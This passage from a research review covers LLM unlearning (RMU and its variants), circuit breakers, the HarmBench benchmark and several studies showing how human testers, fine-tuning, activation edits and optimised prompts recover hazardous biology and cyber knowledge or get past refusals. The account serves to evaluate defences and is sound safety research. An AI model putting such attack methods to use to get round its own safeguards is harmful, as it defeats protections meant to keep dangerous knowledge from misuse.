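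They also reversed the training so that it pushed hazardous tokens away from the reference points. The model forgot roughly as much as before, but its score on harmless questions in a hazardous context dropped to 24.0%. This is good evidence that where the activations end up matters, since everything else was nearly the same. Even so, RA² recovered only about half of the accuracy lost with RMU.

### Why RMU works and when it fails

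In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) suggest how RMU prevents correct answers. If all hazardous tokens have nearly the same activations, the later layers receive little information about the text. The scores for possible next tokens then become partly random, and no token stands out. When the researchers tested Zephyr on 3,260 WMDP questions, the highest next-token score was generally lower after RMU. This would explain why an RMU model often produces nonsense instead of a plausible wrong answer.

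They also found that RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but not in later ones. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, where they already exceeded the target length of 6.5, and the forget loss then stopped falling. This fits the finding that CUT worked by making activations larger.

Their solution, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length at a multiple of the original activation's length. With a multiple of five, an activation of length 10 gets a target of length 50. This made unlearning effective in most layers. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already worked well, it lowered the biology score from 28.8% to 23.7% and the cyber score from 28.8% to 26.5%, but MMLU also fell from 56.8% to 55.0%. This improvement is modest, especially since a biology score below 25% doesn't indicate further loss of knowledge. The main benefit is that developers no longer have to search for a new value of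 c at every layer.

It is still unclear whether size matters as much as these results suggest. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) changed both losses to consider only the direction of the activations, not their size, and let training adjust α. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with general knowledge, their version beat ordinary RMU on three of four models. On Mistral-7B, for example, it scored 0.43, compared with 0.40 for RMU and 0.28 for the original model. But on the fourth model, Llama 3.1, it scored zero. Because they changed two things at once, the gains can't all be credited to direction.

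Their results for ordinary RMU are more worrying, because it left the combined score almost unchanged on the newer models Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3. Poorly chosen settings could be part of the reason, since Ling and colleagues used RMU to cut the biology score of Qwen3-8B, another newer model, from 76.2% to 36.3%. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 72.9% to 57.3%, a far greater loss than RMU caused in the models of 2024.

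Some researchers have tried to make RMU more selective by combining it with other techniques, such as Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR). CIR removes widely shared features from the calculation of each update so that training focuses on what is specific to the hazardous text. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), adding CIR to RMU raised the MMLU score after unlearning from 52.8% to 64.1%, while the score on hazardous cyber questions stayed almost the same.

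RMU is still a standard baseline. *KUDA* (2026) treats it as the best existing method on WMDP and reports better results with a new method.

### Circuit breakers

In June 2024, several of Li's co-authors on the representation engineering paper, including Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, helped develop a related defence called circuit breakers. Li did not work on it. The defence targets harmful outputs instead of a field of knowledge. The training data pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, and one loss pushes the model's activations on these examples away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. As in RMU, another loss keeps activations on harmless text close to those of the frozen model.

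If a model trained with circuit breakers begins to write a harmful answer, its activations should shift away from those it needs to continue, and the answer breaks down. Unlike RMU, circuit breakers don't use a fixed random target or aim to remove the underlying knowledge. The model can therefore still answer ordinary virology questions, but the information needed for a harmful answer may remain in its parameters.

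## Whether the defences hold against attack

In early 2024, researchers had no common way to tell whether one defence was stronger than another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work on automated attacks in *HarmBench* and found at least nine different test set-ups, with comparisons that rarely overlapped. Even a minor setting, such as the length of the answer a model generated before scoring, could change an attack's success rate by up to 30%. Li was eighth of the paper's 12 authors.

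### A common test for attacks

HarmBench is a set of 510 harmful requests with a fixed procedure for scoring the answers. The team started from the usage policies of four AI companies and dropped or rewrote requests that many people might make for good reasons. A hundred of the requests come with background text, such as a profile of someone the attacker wants to deceive. One researcher searched Google for answers to 20 of those hundred and found none, but found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench, an older test.

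The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 classifies most answers. It counts an attempt as successful if the tested model clearly tries to fulfil the request, even badly, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts. This separates a model's safeguards from its competence, which is useful for testing refusal training. It would be a poor test of unlearning, because an unlearned model may try to help but lack the knowledge.

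Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family, but robustness varied considerably between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for improving safety training in stages.

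The team also used HarmBench to test their own defence, R2D2. It trains a model to refuse while GCG, the automated attack published in July 2023, keeps adapting to that model. GCG succeeded in 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. But R2D2 helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG. Testing a defence mainly against the kind of attack it was designed for can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

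### People against the defences

Li's human jailbreak study tested the defences against people who could keep talking to the model. Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced testers 240 HarmBench requests and a chat window, with no access to the model's internals or its next-word probabilities. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started afresh, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. GPT-4o then checked the answers reviewers had approved and could reject them.

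For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the defences and counted a combined success if any attack worked. Two of the attacks used the model's parameters, which the human testers could not see.

| Defence | Human testers (%) | Six automated attacks combined (%) | Best single automated attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
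| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0 (from another paper) | 0 (from another paper) |

LAT trains a model to behave safely while an attack disturbs its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, also uses circuit breakers.

Li and colleagues summarise the result as human attackers succeeding more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. That is accurate for LAT and Cygnet, but human attackers did not reach that rate against the RR version of circuit breakers, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks in this study.

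The Cygnet comparison is less reliable than the others. The 0% comes from the paper that introduced circuit breakers, and Li and colleagues may have used a different system prompt. They also used Cygnet's API, which lets a user continue after the safeguard detects harmful content, whereas the public chat site ends the conversation. The 70.4% counts only requests for which testers could jailbreak the model before the safeguard triggered, and including the rest raises it to 77.5%.

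Cygnet looked safer than RR under automated attacks, but people broke it more often. Automated success rates may therefore be a poor guide even to which of two defences is stronger.

Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated results directly. The automated attacks had one turn, whereas people could take as many as they liked and vary how random the model's answers were. Human testing also costs orders of magnitude more, and the testers' skill varied. A real attacker, however, could spend much longer than 30 minutes on a single request. The grading was also stricter for human attacks, since GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that human reviewers had approved.

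About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. But nobody asked the testers to try single-turn attacks, so the study can't separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human ingenuity. Li and colleagues told the defences' developers about the findings before releasing a dataset of 537 successful conversations, which omits the models' answers and the most sensitive material.

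### RMU in its authors' own tests

RMU should be less vulnerable to jailbreaks than these defences, because a model can't reveal knowledge it no longer has. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues checked for remaining knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer tested.

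They also ran GCG against Yi-34B on two hazardous questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity. GCG got answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The model treated with RMU still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. Two questions are too few to establish how often the attack would fail, and the researchers called the experiment qualitative.

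Fine-tuning on the cyber forget set restored the knowledge. The published result comes from the first release, which used CUT, but Li and colleagues draw the same conclusion about RMU.

The human jailbreak study then tested RMU on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Li, Han and colleagues turned 43 of WMDP's biology questions into open-ended ones and graded the answers by hand. Human testers recovered answers to 22 of them (51.2%). The six automated attacks together recovered 25.6%, and no single attack recovered more than 11.6%.

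The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to recover this knowledge within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them choose their questions. The testers then spent 240 hours in total, or about 11 hours for each question they recovered. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers may need expertise in the field to do better.

With only 43 questions, the success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The original model probably could not have answered all 43 either, so the testers may have recovered more than half of the answers it could give. This result counts especially against RMU because the testers needed only a chat window, and an attacker has at least that much access under the WMDP paper's threat model.

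### RMU in outside tests

Most outside researchers gave themselves more access to the model. In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai, in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined the model's activations and found that RMU mainly works by flooding them with "junk" when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge. They concluded that RMU has a shallow effect that is easy to reverse and a deeper one that keeps some knowledge inaccessible.

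In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared RMU with NPO, another unlearning method, and with DPO, which they used to train a model to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. They applied all three methods to Zephyr-7B, which originally scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Their attacks used the model's parameters or activations.

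| Type of test | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | Refusal training with DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on five hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Changing activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding optimised text to the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing selected parameters | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

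RMU was the best at keeping answers out of the intermediate layers, which agrees with the WMDP paper's probe results. But every other attack recovered more from the RMU model than from the model trained to refuse. An attacker with the weights could therefore undo RMU more easily than refusal training, the kind of safeguard it was meant to improve on. RMU did less damage to general knowledge, however. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1% after RMU and to 49.7% after refusal training.

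Łucki and colleagues also explain why GCG failed in the WMDP paper. RMU adds noise to the activations, and standard GCG works poorly with noise, so it can fail even when the knowledge is still there. Their adapted version raised the model's multiple-choice score from 29.9% to 53.9%. However, the model's written answers under this attack were often wrong and overconfident, so a recovered score doesn't guarantee useful help.

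Fine-tuning on harmless material also reversed the effect of unlearning. Ten examples from the retain set brought the RMU model's biology score back to 61.6%, and 1,000 restored it fully. Ten texts on other subjects can't have taught the model hundreds of specialised answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived unlearning.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. According to Łucki and colleagues, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found in 2024 that, with RMU and two other methods, fine-tuning on some of the removed facts brought back others that were not directly related. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues reversed unlearning by fine-tuning on small amounts of loosely related text. In one case, training on public medical articles was enough to make an unlearned model produce harmful information. Both attacks require access to the model's weights or to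 a provider's fine-tuning service.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests put substantial new information into the model. Such a test may reteach the model the answers, so a high score doesn't prove that unlearning failed. This is a fair objection to fine-tuning on a large part of the forget set, as in the WMDP paper. It applies much less to the ten harmless examples, and hardly at all to changing the activations, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

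### Tests that use only prompts

RMU has held up better in tests that use only prompts, apart from Li's. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) recovered what Łucki and colleagues describe as moderate amounts of knowledge. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried a range of fixed rewordings on eight unlearning methods. None raised RMU's score much, but one raised the score of another method, ELM, to 57.3%.

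Even so, Jang and colleagues found signs that some knowledge remained after RMU. The RMU model gave properly formatted answers to only 40% of the biology questions, but about 40% of those answers were correct. The researchers scored every badly formatted answer at 25%, the rate expected from guessing, which brought the overall score down to about 30%. The properly formatted answers may have been to the questions that RMU disrupted least, so their accuracy is not a good estimate of what the model still knew overall.

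These results probably differ from Li's because a person can see how the model responds and try something else, whereas a fixed rewording stays the same. The models and question formats also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran five attacks through the model's input and six that altered its activations or weights. They successfully attacked every unlearning method they tested.

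Some evidence favours RMU. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that one test recovered no knowledge from a variant called ILU-RMU, and suggests that refusal and unlearning work separately in that model. The test worked properly only on that model.

### How far the closed-model reply goes

Li and colleagues can reply to attacks that need the model's weights by saying that they designed RMU for closed models, whose provider can repeat unlearning after any fine-tuning. A co-author repeated this point in answer to Arditi and Chughtai, but also welcomed their tests and wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning.

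The reply is a good answer to Arditi and Chughtai, and to most of the attacks by Łucki and colleagues, as long as the weights stay secret. It also covers the fine-tuning attacks by Deeb and Roger and by Hu and colleagues, but only if the provider repeats unlearning after every fine-tuning. Since ten harmless biology texts can undo RMU, an ordinary customer could restore hazardous knowledge by accident. A provider would therefore have to treat every fine-tuned model as a risk, even those from trusted customers.

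The optimised text that Łucki and colleagues produced is a harder case. They needed access to the model's internals to find it, but anyone who has the text can type it into a chat window. An attacker would need a copy of the model to find such text, or a copy of a model similar enough for the same text to work on both.

The reply doesn't address the attacks by Li's human testers, who had neither the weights nor a fine-tuning service. For closed models, the remaining argument for RMU is that it slows extraction and gives the provider more time to notice. Eleven hours of work per answer is a real obstacle for someone who needs many answers, especially if the provider watches for repeated attempts.

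### Filtering the training data

Filtering is meant to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start, but the WMDP paper warned that fine-tuning could put it back. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* on text about dual-use biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this text with no loss of general ability, whereas RMU failed after ten examples.

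The likely reason is that RMU leaves most of the knowledge in the parameters, so fine-tuning only has to make it accessible again, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject. Filtering is therefore more promising for open-weight models, where the developer can't intervene after release, but it can't help with existing models. Filtering also failed in the genetic model that Wei and colleagues studied, so the result may not carry over to every kind of model.

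### Safeguards in Meta's 2026 reports

The safeguards Meta names for its Muse Spark models, such as refusals and long-term monitoring of users, limit what people can get from a model but don't remove its knowledge. Monitoring also addresses a weakness that Li's study exposed, since someone who spends hours rephrasing a dangerous question leaves a pattern that a single refusal would not reveal. Meta withholds the full list of its safeguards, so it is unclear whether it also uses unlearning or filtering.
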